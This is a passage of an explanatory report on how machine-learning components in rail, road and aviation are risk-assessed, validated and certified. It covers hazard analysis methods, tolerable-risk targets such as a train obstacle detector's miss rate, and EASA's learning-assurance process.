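# How AI in transport and infrastructure is risk-assessed, validated and supervised

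## What AI does in transport and infrastructure, and why it is hard to certify

Artificial intelligence in transport and infrastructure mostly means machine learning. Engineers collect examples, such as camera images labelled "person" or "clear track", and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model, usually a neural network, until its outputs match the labels closely enough. The trained model is an AI component, one part of a larger machine. It may detect obstacles ahead of a train, identify a runway for a pilot or find cracked rails in inspection images. Railways, airlines and utilities have relied on software for decades, and regulators have well-tried methods for checking it before approving it for use. Those methods depend on tracing each thing the software does to a written rule. Most of the difficulty in certifying a trained model arises because it has no such rules.

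### What stands between a wrong output and an accident

How much a wrong output matters depends on what it leads to. In a driverless car it usually leads to movement, and nobody in the car reviews the model's output before the car acts on it. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). State data show that it provided 1,528,823 rides in California that month, about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

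Rail is at an earlier stage. On 8 September 2026 Siemens Mobility, Deutsche Bahn and their partners presented a driverless train, according to Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026). The train prepared itself, left the depot and ran to its first station, with onboard sensors to detect obstacles. Mediafax's *Tren fără mecanic, testat cu succes în Germania* adds that standardisation and authorisation must come before commercial service. A later project for rail depots explicitly relies on AI to detect obstacles, according to the title of Siemens' *Consortium Develops Secure Remote Control with AI-based Obstacle Detection for Train Operations*.

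In *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues, of the French rail safety authority, put such uses in a separate class, based on whether a person systematically reviews the output. A system belongs in this class even if conventional, already approved software applies the brake, because that software acts on the trained model's output.

In other uses, AI assists a person who makes the decisions. Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* describes two joint projects that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) completed around 2021 with the Swiss start-up Daedalean, one on visual landing guidance and one on spotting other aircraft. With such an aid, the pilot still flies the approach. Progress since then has been slow. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation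 authorities, EASA (2026) lists help for aircrew and air traffic controllers among the uses that the industry is still exploring.

The third kind of use guides maintenance. Boucault and colleagues give the example of a system that analyses rails for cracks and proposes preventive work. They reasonably class it with the uses where a person decides, but they point out that a maintenance planner can question a false alarm but has nothing to question when the system misses a crack. The harm builds up slowly, however, so a second inspection may still catch the crack in time. Under EASA's approach, a tool may need no approval of its own if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs, but it does need approval if a safety-related activity relies on those outputs unchecked.

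Each sector grades automation on its own scale. The road levels come from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and the aviation levels come from EASA. *Safe.trAIn*, an article from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, lists the rail grades.

| Level | Road (SAE) | Rail (grade of automation, GoA) | Aviation (EASA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver does all the driving; system may warn or intervene briefly | Driver runs the train on sight | AI gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision |
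| 1 | System steers or controls speed | Driver drives, with some technical help, for instance in braking | AI assists; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | System does both; driver watches throughout | Train runs itself between stops; driver starts it and works the doors | AI selects and carries out actions; the person oversees and can override |
| 3 | System drives in stated conditions; person takes over on request | No driver; an attendant works the doors and can take over | AI decides and acts; a person safeguards it remotely (3A) or takes no part (3B) |
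| 4 | System drives in stated conditions and needs no one to take over | No driving staff on board; a control centre can intervene | – |
| 5 | System drives wherever a person could | – | – |

The same level number can mean different degrees of automation on the road, aviation and rail scales. A Waymo taxi is at level 4 on the road scale, but its nearest aviation equivalent is level 3, which EASA's guidance first covered in a draft of June 2026 (EASA, 2026). The rail grades describe who is on the train, regardless of whether it uses AI. Fully automatic metros have run on conventional software since the 1980s, starting in Kobe and Lille. They can do this because both the track and the train carry special communication equipment. An automatic train on unmodified track has to recognise lineside signals with its own cameras, and it uses trained models to interpret the images.

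None of the scales measures risk, either. A level 1 aid that misleads a pilot on approach could do more damage than a level 4 shuttle moving at walking pace.

### Hazards, risks and conditions of use

A driverless regional train can use a camera and a trained model to detect obstacles on the track ahead. In the slides *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, Siemens engineer Zeller calls obstacle detection the most critical new on-board system for trains without staff. The slides also introduce safe.trAIn, a German research project on driverless regional trains.

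A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as the train moving towards an obstacle that the detector has missed. Risk combines how probable the hazard is with how severe the resulting accident would be. Engineers traditionally trace a hazard back to a fault. For example, a memory chip decays (the fault), a stored number changes (an error), the detector reports a clear track (a failure), and the train keeps moving towards a person (the hazard). There may still be no accident if the person gets out of the way.

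The same hazard can also arise without any fault. Suppose the model is weak at detecting dark clothing against dark ballast, and one evening someone in a dark coat crosses the track. The model may miss them even though all the hardware and software work as designed. Zeller, following the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, describes this as a functional insufficiency that meets a triggering condition. For trained models, these insufficiencies are a greater worry than faults, because they can go unnoticed until the triggering condition occurs.

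A safety function is a task a system must perform to prevent a hazard or keep it from causing harm, such as braking for an obstacle. In that example, the function includes the camera, the model, the brake control and the brakes, and what the model has to get right depends on the other parts. Boucault and colleagues show this with a simplified detector that sorts the view ahead into six classes: no obstacle, human, animal, tree, rock and smoke. The train makes an emergency stop for the four solid obstacles, continues if the track is clear, and accelerates to the maximum permitted speed for smoke, presumably to get clear of a fire.

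A train's obstacle detector with six classes can make thirty kinds of mistake. Twelve of them, such as labelling a human as a tree, change nothing, because the train brakes either way. Eight can kill, because the detector reports a solid obstacle as clear track or as smoke. If it reports smoke, the train may even accelerate towards the obstacle. A single accuracy figure for the model would combine all thirty. European rail authorities therefore authorise whole vehicles or fixed installations, never an AI component by itself.

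The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which developers intend a system to work. AutomatedTrain has a narrow ODD. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German rail digitalisation programme, it covers runs without passengers, at 40 km/h at most, under full supervision by the European Train Control System. Because that signalling system already keeps trains apart, the developers could leave collisions between trains out of the detector's task.

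A train braking at a steady rate *a* from speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, so at three times the speed, the detector has to find a person nine times as far away. At an illustrative 0.8 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is about 77 metres from 40 km/h and about 694 metres from 120 km/h.

The same figures show the difference between verification and validation. Suppose the requirement is to detect an adult on the track at 300 metres. Verification checks whether the detector meets that requirement, and validation checks whether the requirement is right for the real use. At 40 km/h, 300 metres is more than enough, but on a 120 km/h line a train whose detector passed verification would still hit the person.

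### How engineers assure conventional software

Suppose a hazard analysis shows a train could derail by taking a curve too fast. Engineers write a requirement that the software apply the emergency brake if the train exceeds its permitted speed by more than 5 km/h. They break the requirement into pieces small enough to program, write the code for each piece, and record which lines implement which requirement. They also test each requirement, in this case at 4, 5 and 6 km/h over the permitted speed.

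Reviewers can trace this record from the requirements to the code to find requirements that nobody has implemented or tested, and from the code back to the requirements to find lines that no requirement calls for. Coverage tools measure how much of the code the tests have run, and regulators ask for more of this evidence where a failure would be more severe.

Three tests can represent thousands of possible speeds because the program contains one comparison at that point and a reviewer can read it. Boucault and colleagues write that the software gives the expected result if the rules are complete, correctly coded and correctly executed. Completeness is hard to establish, but the rules are written down, so people can debate them.

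### Why tracing fails for a trained model

Developers use machine learning to detect people on the track because no engineer can define a person in terms of pixels. Training images take the place of a definition. Zeller calls this "specification by example", but the examples do not specify exactly where the boundary lies between a person and anything else.

Boucault and colleagues break the resulting error into two gaps, using the example of a model that has to recognise a "proceed" signal. A true boundary separates all images of such signals from all other images. The chosen type of model may be unable to reproduce this boundary exactly, which leaves a gap between it and the best boundary that type of model could achieve. Training may then fall short of that best boundary, leaving a second gap. This can happen because the images do not represent some situations, or because the procedure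 settles on parameter values that no small adjustment improves, although better ones exist elsewhere. Some of these boundaries may be unknown in practice, so engineers can only estimate the total error from test images. Boucault and colleagues doubt that a formal proof of accuracy is within reach and expect any safety demonstration to be partly statistical.

Reviewers can learn little about how a neural network will behave by reading the finished model. The program that runs it is short and ordinary. It multiplies, adds, applies a simple function and repeats, and engineers can trace and test every line. But much the same lines run for every image, so a single test image can exercise nearly all the code, and full coverage is no evidence that the network will detect pedestrians. Its behaviour depends on the parameter values, often millions of them, and no single value corresponds to a requirement.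 EASA's March 2024 concept paper on machine learning uses the term "black box" for this. It also reports that aviation's safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards AI that reasons from explicitly stated knowledge, which suggests that the obstacle is more than paperwork.

Testing at a few well-chosen points also provides much weaker evidence. Zeller lists highly non-linear behaviour among the reasons these systems are hard to assure, since a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output. A detector that finds a person at 200 and at 220 metres will probably find one at 210, but no readable comparison in the code guarantees it. The input can also change in ways that nobody thinks of as a change to the software. Boucault and colleagues mention that ageing sensors or a different tint in the windscreen in front of the camera could degrade accuracy, but they report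 no measurements, so the size of the effect on a real train is an open question.

AI in transport is also hard to certify because nobody can list in advance every situation it will encounter. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone in California, and the next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding up traffic. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the state then barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, citing "recurring incursions" and similar incidents in May. Waymo said the construction-zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions, and suspended its commercial freeway rides in every market.

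The regulator named no faulty component, so the case does not prove that a trained model failed. It does show a problem with lists, because any engineer would include "construction zone", yet that entry covers countless arrangements of cones, vehicles and people. The interim remedy was a smaller ODD.

There is some disagreement about how much of the old method still applies. In *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, Werner (2025) calls a requirements-based certification framework unsuitable for AI-based systems. EASA takes a narrower position, which seems better. It holds that requirements still govern the system as a whole but can't be traced through the layers that come from training. For those layers, EASA proposes learning assurance, which is planned evidence that the data, the training and the resulting model are fit for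 the intended function. Learning assurance depends heavily on the ODD, which determines what data the developers must collect.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) lists the link from the system's operating conditions to the component's operational design domain (ODD), and from there to the network, among the key remaining challenges. In its 2024 paper, EASA said it would at first accept no trained components at level A or B, the two most critical levels for aviation software and hardware. A failure at level A could be catastrophic.

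### The order of work

For the driverless train, engineers first establish what a missed obstacle could lead to and how often the train may miss one, because that rate determines how good the detector has to be. They then check the training data and the model against that rate. Some error will remain, so they add protection that does not depend on the model being right, such as a second sensor or a lower speed in fog. They test the whole train in simulation, on closed track and in supervised running. They also decide what control centre staff will watch for and whether they can realistically step in.

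The evidence from all this goes to the authority that approves the train. After approval, the model still has to be monitored in service because the railway keeps changing. In an example from Boucault and colleagues, the infrastructure manager installs signals with a new type of housing, and a model trained on the old ones may become less accurate even though its code has not changed. When monitoring detects this, the engineers return to the data.

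## Finding hazards and deciding how much risk is tolerable

Engineers use hazard analysis, a family of methods developed for hardware and conventional software, to trace how an obstacle detector's errors could lead to an accident. The tolerable frequency of such accidents is a policy decision, which regulators have expressed as general principles and, in some sectors, as numbers.

### Failure-mode analysis and fault trees

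Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts. Analysts list what each part has to do, ask how it could fail, trace each failure to its effect on the whole train, and rank the results. For the camera on the driverless regional train, one failure might be a frozen image. The model would keep receiving an old picture of clear track, and the train would keep going. A counter in each image would reveal the problem, but engineers might not think to add one without going through the parts one by one.

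The row for the trained model is less useful. An analyst can easily write down the failure, "reports clear track when a person is present", and its effect. But the causes column would have to list every combination of clothing, light, posture and background that the model handles badly, and nobody knows all of them.

A related method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), comes from the chemical industry. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes how a team of experts uses guide words such as "no", "too much" and "too little" to find deviations from the intended behaviour. If the team applies "too much" to the detector's distance estimate, it identifies a case where a person is closer than the model reports and the train brakes late.

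In fault tree analysis, analysts start from an accident, such as "train hits a person it could have stopped for", and work down through the combinations of events that would cause it. An OR gate joins events that are each enough to cause the one above, such as a brake failure or a missed detection, and their probabilities roughly add if they are small. An AND gate joins events that must happen together, such as a camera and a laser scanner both missing the person, and their probabilities multiply if they are independent.

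If two sensors each miss one person in 100, and their misses are independent, the pair will miss one person in 10,000. If one encounter in 1,000 also happens in fog thick enough to blind both sensors, the pair will miss about 11 people in 10,000, ten of them because of the fog.

A fault tree also needs a probability for "model misses person", which is unlike a hardware failure rate. A brake valve that wears out is about as likely to fail one day as the next, but a model that misses one person in 1,000 overall may detect everyone in daylight and miss most people in dark coats at dusk. Its miss rate therefore depends on how often it encounters such people, and can change when the train moves to another line. Checking several images helps less than multiplying their miss probabilities suggests, because images taken a fraction of a second apart show nearly the same scene.

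### Severity, exposure and controllability

Car makers grade hazards from malfunctioning electronics under ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles. They score each hazardous situation on how severe the injuries could be (severity, S0 to S3), how often the vehicle is in that situation (exposure, E0 to E4) and how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid harm (controllability, C0 to C3). The scores determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, and D has the strictest development requirements. If no score is zero, adding the three numbers gives the same result as the standard's table. A sum of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A, while a lower sum calls only for ordinary quality management.

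If a car fails to brake for a pedestrian in a city, the injury could be fatal (S3), and pedestrians are common there (E4). If an attentive driver would almost always brake anyway (C1), the three ratings add up to eight and the hazard gets ASIL B. In a driverless car, nobody can prevent the collision (C3) unless the pedestrian can jump clear, so the same failure gets ASIL D.

The ASIL grade determines how carefully engineers must work, but it does not measure how well the model performs. ASIL D sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour, or one in 100 million hours. A computer can meet that target while running a network that fails to detect children.

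In *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, Thomas and Conrad (2025) think that careful work on data, requirements and testing might bring a trained component on its own to about the level of ordinary quality management, or perhaps to an initial safety level. That is too low for most safety-critical uses. They also cite ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, which adds insufficient AI outputs to the errors developers must address.

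### Harm without a fault

ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers cases such as a system failing to detect a person in a dark coat against dark ballast. Engineers sort the situations a system may encounter by whether they know about them and whether the system handles them safely. They look for conditions that trigger a wrong response, test them, and then improve the system or narrow its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to operate. If they find that a low sun blinds the camera, for example, they can add another sensor or a speed limit.

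*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the European Commission's research centre, distinguishes gaps in the specification from shortfalls in the implementation. On the train, a specification gap might be that nobody decided how it should respond to a person standing just beside the track, while an implementation shortfall might be a sensor whose range is too short in heavy rain.

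European road law makes a similar distinction between faults and insufficiencies. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles, separates "functional safety", which concerns malfunctions, from "operational safety", which concerns hazards such as missed detections, fog and foreseeable misuse.

SOTIF suits trained models better than FMEA or ISO 26262 does, because it deals with the errors these models typically make. It is weakest on dangerous situations nobody has thought of. Engineers tend to propose conditions that people find difficult, such as darkness or glare, whereas a network may fail because of a pattern on a jacket that no human would notice. Driving in real conditions will uncover some of these weaknesses, but no analysis on paper can show that few remain.

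### Unsafe control actions

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which focuses on commands rather than parts. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of what controls what, and examine each command in turn. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), a paper on a medical robot, lists the ways a command can be unsafe: it may be missing when needed, present when it should not be, too early, too late, or wrong in duration or content.

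The train's emergency brake command is missing if the train does not brake for a person on the track. It is unwanted if the train brakes for a shadow and standing passengers fall. It is late if the person is already within the train's stopping distance when the command comes. It is too short if the train releases the brake when the person it is braking for passes behind a signal mast.

In the signal-mast case, the camera has no view of the person, the model correctly reports that nobody is visible, and the brake control responds as intended. The train may still hit someone, because no requirement made the system keep track of the person once they were out of view. STPA can reveal this hazard, which analysts could easily overlook if they checked the parts one by one.

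STPA does not provide a probability. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), which considers FMEA and STPA for machine learning, notes that STPA does not focus on failures or on how likely a risk is. STPA identifies which wrong outputs would be dangerous, but not which images produce them.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is harder to apply when a single network handles everything from sensor input to steering, because there are fewer separate commands to examine. *UniSTPA* (2025) proposes a version for these end-to-end driving systems and reports that earlier studies mostly covered individual modules of conventional designs. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) proposes another extension, DeepSTPA.

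Published comparisons of these methods do not establish which works best for a trained model. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to the same forward collision avoidance system and got similar results. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Zio, 2022) examined automatic emergency braking, which is closer to the train's detector. It judged the methods using a technology acceptance model, so it is stronger evidence of how readily engineers could use them than of how many hazards they would find.

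*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favors System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) over functional hazard analysis, but it covers software-intensive systems in general rather than machine learning specifically. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) covers machine-learned components, and describes hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) as easier to carry out and explain than STPA.

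Combining methods is sensible. STPA or HAZOP can identify the dangerous outputs, SOTIF analysis can identify the conditions that might produce them, and a fault tree can combine the resulting probabilities. The European Commission requires road vehicle manufacturers to work both down from hazards and up from the design, and names FMEA, fault trees and STPA as possible methods.

### Principles for tolerable risk

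British safety law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). An operator must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. If a thermal camera costs 20,000 euros per train per year and would prevent one death in every 100 train-years, the operator would pay 2 million euros per death prevented. It would have to show that this cost is grossly disproportionate before leaving the camera out.

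This test is awkward to apply to trained models because the developer can always collect more images, and nobody knows before retraining how many deaths the extra images would prevent.

French rail engineers have traditionally required a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces, a principle called GAMAB. This avoids putting a price on safeguards, but it needs a comparable existing system with a known safety record. A third approach is to set a maximum accident or failure rate and show that the system stays below it.

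European rail law has room for all these ways of thinking. In Regulation 402/2013, the European Union (2013) lets whoever proposes a change to the railway show that a risk is acceptable in any of three ways:

- by following a recognised code of practice that covers the hazard;
- by comparison with a similar reference system that has already proved acceptably safe in use;
- by estimating the risk explicitly and comparing it with a criterion.

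To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the proposer may use codes of practice, comparison with a reference system, explicit risk estimation, or a combination of these. The independent assessor may not impose a particular method. If a code of practice or a reference system covers a hazard, the proposer does not have to estimate its risk separately.

Thomas and Conrad consider these options for learned obstacle detection and find the first two of little help. They know of no universal code of practice for safety-critical machine learning. A reference system must operate in similar conditions, and driverless metros, despite their long record, run in a protected environment where people and fallen trees seldom reach the track.

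A human train driver is another possible reference, but the figures for human performance conflict. Thomas and Conrad report that simple approaches assume one human error per 1,000 hours, which would set a demanding standard for the machine. They also cite recent research in which drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility, because they had little chance to see the obstacle and react in time. A railway using the 30% figure as its standard could accept a much weaker detector.

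The remaining method is explicit estimation. Earlier analyses that Thomas and Conrad cite assign automated driving functions a safety integrity level (SIL) of 1 or 2, and in exceptional cases 3. In rail practice, SIL 1 corresponds to a dangerous failure rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ per hour, and SIL 3 to one between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. The safe.trAIn project settled on a 1% probability of failure on demand, which means the system is allowed to fail once in every 100 times it is needed.

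### Numerical targets in rail, aviation and road transport

Regulation 402/2013 also sets design targets for failures of technical functions. If a failure could directly cause an accident with many deaths, it may occur at most 10⁻⁹ times per operating hour. If the likely result is an accident affecting very few people, with at least one death, the limit is 10⁻⁷. A developer who meets the target does not have to reduce that risk further.

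The number alone is not enough, because the European Union also requires developers to control systematic faults, which are built into a design rather than caused by wear, by following processes in recognised standards. These faults are the main concern for a trained model, but Thomas and Conrad report that the rail software standard EN 50716 mentions AI without explaining how to certify it.

Aviation's best-known target, set in European and American guidance for large aeroplanes, is that a catastrophic failure condition, such as the loss of all flight control, should occur at most about once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). The figure comes from a rough calculation. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused around a tenth of them, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Regulators did not want new designs to be worse. They assumed that an aeroplane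 had about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ each.

Aviation engineers calculate this rate for equipment that breaks. They do not assign a probability to errors in conventional software, but develop the software more rigorously when its failure would be more severe. Neither method suits a trained model well, because its errors come from its design but engineers have to measure them statistically.

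For road vehicles, a footnote to the European Commission's 2022 regulation suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an "indicative aggregated acceptance criteria" that "could be considered" when automated vehicles enter the market. The Commission derived the figure from EU accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leaves no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. Ciuffo and colleagues describe the footnote as "merely one example".

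The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the 2022 regulation in March 2026 and added rules for automated valet parking, but left the footnote in place. The parking rules set an absolute standard, unlike the footnote's comparative one, and require a car parking itself at no more than 30 km/h to avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in its path.

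A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each running ten hours a day, would cause about one death every 2.7 years at a rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. Because the rate is hourly, a shuttle averaging 10 km/h could cause four times as many deaths per kilometre as a coach averaging 40 km/h and still meet the same figure. Ciuffo and colleagues accept deaths per kilometre or per trip as alternatives.

The road and aviation figures are not directly comparable. The road figure counts deaths from all causes, including those of people outside the vehicle, while the aviation figure counts occurrences of a single failure condition, and each occurrence could kill hundreds of people.

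### Comparison with the average driver

Many people would accept a driverless car once it is safer than the average human driver. The argument for this standard is that if a system causes fewer deaths than the drivers it would replace, delaying its use leads to more deaths, and that the system may become even safer with use.

But the average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or speeding. A sober, rested person who switches to a car that is only slightly safer than average may face more risk than before. Ciuffo and colleagues acknowledge that the 10⁻⁷ figure leaves out the performance of careful drivers, although the regulation requires manufacturers to consider it where data exist. Some approval rules therefore use a "competent and careful" driver as the standard.

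A lower total number of deaths can also hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. In a hypothetical city, human drivers kill 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians over some period, while driverless cars doing the same driving would kill 20 occupants and 60 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by a fifth, but deaths among pedestrians, who never chose the technology, would rise by half.

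The European Commission requires manufacturers to show that an automated system does not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. A car that is worse at avoiding pedestrians crossing the road should therefore fail, however well it protects its occupants. But this protection depends on how finely the manufacturer divides the scenarios. If "pedestrian crossing" is a single scenario, better detection of most adults could hide worse detection of wheelchair users.

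Public reaction is another reason to set a stricter standard. Ciuffo and colleagues note that society is particularly unwilling to accept crashes involving automated vehicles, and suggest tightening the acceptance criteria over time. A reduction in total deaths is a strong reason to allow a system on the road, but using it as the only test gives too little protection to people outside the vehicle.

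### A target for the train's obstacle detector

The driverless regional train needs a target that engineers can compare with test results. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose the railway tolerates 10⁻⁷ collisions per train-hour, or one in 10 million hours, and a train encounters one obstacle per 1,000 train-hours. The permitted miss rate is the tolerated collision rate divided by the encounter rate:

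10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴

The detector may therefore miss at most one obstacle in 10,000, assuming that every miss ends in a collision and that nothing else causes one. This limit would double if people got out of the way in half of all cases, and halve if the brakes and other equipment accounted for half the tolerated rate.

The calculation must also leave out obstacles that appear too late for the train to stop. If these made up just one in 10,000 of all obstacles, they would account for every failure the 10⁻⁴ target allows, even with a perfect detector. The finding that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions suggests that the true share is far larger. The target therefore applies only to obstacles the train could have stopped for. The railway has to deal with the others through measures such as fences or lower speeds.

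The encounter rate is the weakest number in the calculation, because few railways will have counted every person, animal and branch that a train could have stopped for. The permitted miss rate changes in proportion:

| Encounter rate | Permitted misses per encounter |
|---|---|
| One per 100 train-hours | 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) |
| One per 1,000 train-hours | 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000) |
| One per 10,000 train-hours | 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) |
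| One per 100,000 train-hours | 10⁻² (1 in 100) |

The safe.trAIn project's 1% target would meet the illustrative limit only if obstacles were as rare as in the last row. At one obstacle per 1,000 train-hours, it would permit a collision every 100,000 train-hours, 100 times the tolerated rate. Two reasonable-looking targets can differ this widely, but the gap does not show that 1% is wrong, because the project derived its figure differently.

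Counting obstacles on the line improves the estimate of how often trains encounter them, but slowly. If trains with human drivers record five obstacles in 5,000 hours, the average is one per 1,000 hours, but with so few events the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.3 per 1,000 hours. The permitted miss rate could then be anywhere from about 3 in 10,000 to 4 in 100,000. Under European Union rules for explicit risk estimates, minor changes in the assumptions must not lead to significantly different requirements. A target based on those five obstacles would be hard to defend under that rule, so the cautious choice is to design for the high end of the encounter range.

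Applying a risk limit as an average over the whole line can also leave some people exposed to much more risk than others. Suppose trains spend 5% of their time on a stretch beside a school, where they encounter half of all obstacles. On that stretch they meet one obstacle per 100 train-hours, so the same hourly limit would permit the detector to miss only one obstacle in 100,000. The railway could require that performance from the detector, or it could put up a fence so that trains meet fewer obstacles.

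## Checking the data and the trained model

The driverless train's detector should miss at most one obstacle in 10,000, and its developers still have to test whether it meets that target. Aviation has a detailed procedure for this, EASA's learning assurance, and most of it would also apply to a camera on a train.

### EASA's W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and code down the left side and the matching tests up the right. EASA adds a second V for components that learn from data, making a W. In the first V, developers prepare the data, train a model and check it. In the second, they put the model on the computer that will run it in service and check it again.

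The work starts with requirements and the operational design domain (ODD). EASA separates the whole system's operating conditions from the ODD of the trained component, which may be narrower. The train might run in heavy snow even though the detector's ODD ends at light snow, as long as another measure, such as a lower speed, compensates. The component's ODD also includes conditions that matter only to the camera, such as contrast and blur from vibration. Developers occasionally make a range wider than the railway needs, because training on images darker than any conditions on the line may help the detector on the darkest real evenings.

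Developers next specify how accurate and detailed the images must be, how they will trace each one to its source and how annotators should label it. Labels need particular care when the target is this strict. If annotators mislabel one image in 1,000, a test set of 100,000 images of people contains about 100 wrong labels, while a detector that just meets the target misses only ten people. Staff can re-examine every image where the label and the detector disagree, but they won't find the errors where an annotator and the detector both overlook the same person, because the test counts those images as correct.

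After collecting images, developers clean them and may crop or rescale them. EASA's list of error sources includes people or tools that remove presumed outliers. They might discard an image of a person lying across the rails at night, for example. The list also includes a change of camera between development and service. Some choices also create requirements that don't come from the train's original needs. If developers crop every image to the track, the detector can't detect someone about to step onto it. EASA wants developers to pass such "derived requirements" back to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system.

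The developers then divide the data into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model's parameters, use the validation set to choose between versions, and keep the test set for checking the result. For safety-related uses, EASA requires that the test set share no data point with the other two. Two video frames taken 40 milliseconds apart meet this rule because they are different data points, but if one goes into the training set and the other into the test set, the detector may get the second right only because it was trained on a nearly identical image. Dividing the data by place and day largely avoids this problem.

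Before training, developers record the type of model, the learning algorithm, the error measure that training will minimise and how they will set the initial parameter values. EASA's 2024 guidance excludes models that keep learning in service. EASA's June 2026 draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

The first check of the trained model uses the test set, and an overall score is not enough. In *MLEAP*, Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues ask what 95% accuracy means and how the remaining 5% of errors are distributed. On the train, the same number of misses could be scattered among distant branches or concentrated on crouching track workers. *MLEAP* summarises a two-year project for EASA by Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis.

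Developers train the model on large computers, and after it passes its tests they often have to shrink it for the computer on the train, for instance by storing each parameter with fewer digits. If the detector reports a person whenever its score exceeds 0.50, and shrinking the model changes a score from 0.503 to 0.498, the detector will miss a person it would have reported before. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that engineers cannot find such differences by checking each piece of software or hardware separately. They have to check the smaller model once it is part of the larger system.

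Under EASA's guidance, developers document every transformation of the trained model, show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour, and rerun the test set on the converted model. Totals can mislead here too, since two versions may each miss ten people in 100,000 but miss different people. Engineers then integrate the component and return to ordinary methods to verify that the system meets its requirements. If the railway later replaces the on-board computer, the engineers have to work out which of these checks to repeat.

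### Related methods and a delayed standard

AMLAS, a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, covers similar ground in six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers also write part of a safety case, a structured argument that the component is acceptably safe. They must therefore explain why the component is safe enough as well as record what they did, though the argument is only as strong as the tests that support it.

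ISO/PAS 8800, the road-vehicle specification, addresses safety throughout development and deployment, according to SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026). The SAE document covers only development and contains no mandatory requirements.

Aviation has no equivalent yet. SAE and EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation equipment, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one, which will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee drew on AMLAS and adopted the W shape. The first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and it excludes levels A and B.

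The committee has missed its publication date. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target of June 2026, while the committee was still working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. By late October, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* showed it as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues had already reported EASA's concern that the standard might come too late to support the agency's AI rules. Those rules were still in draft in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

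According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) thinks the draft focuses too much on how developers work and too little on evaluating the model they deploy. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, such as the expected error and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and then to show that the deployed system meets them.

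That concern is reasonable, because a developer could complete every step and still produce a detector that misses one person in 100. The FAA has tried its approach on a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins described the network, its ODD and its training data, and supplied test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on the evidence that would satisfy the rules. This case is much easier than a detector that controls a train's brakes, because the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion.

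### Whether the data are complete and representative

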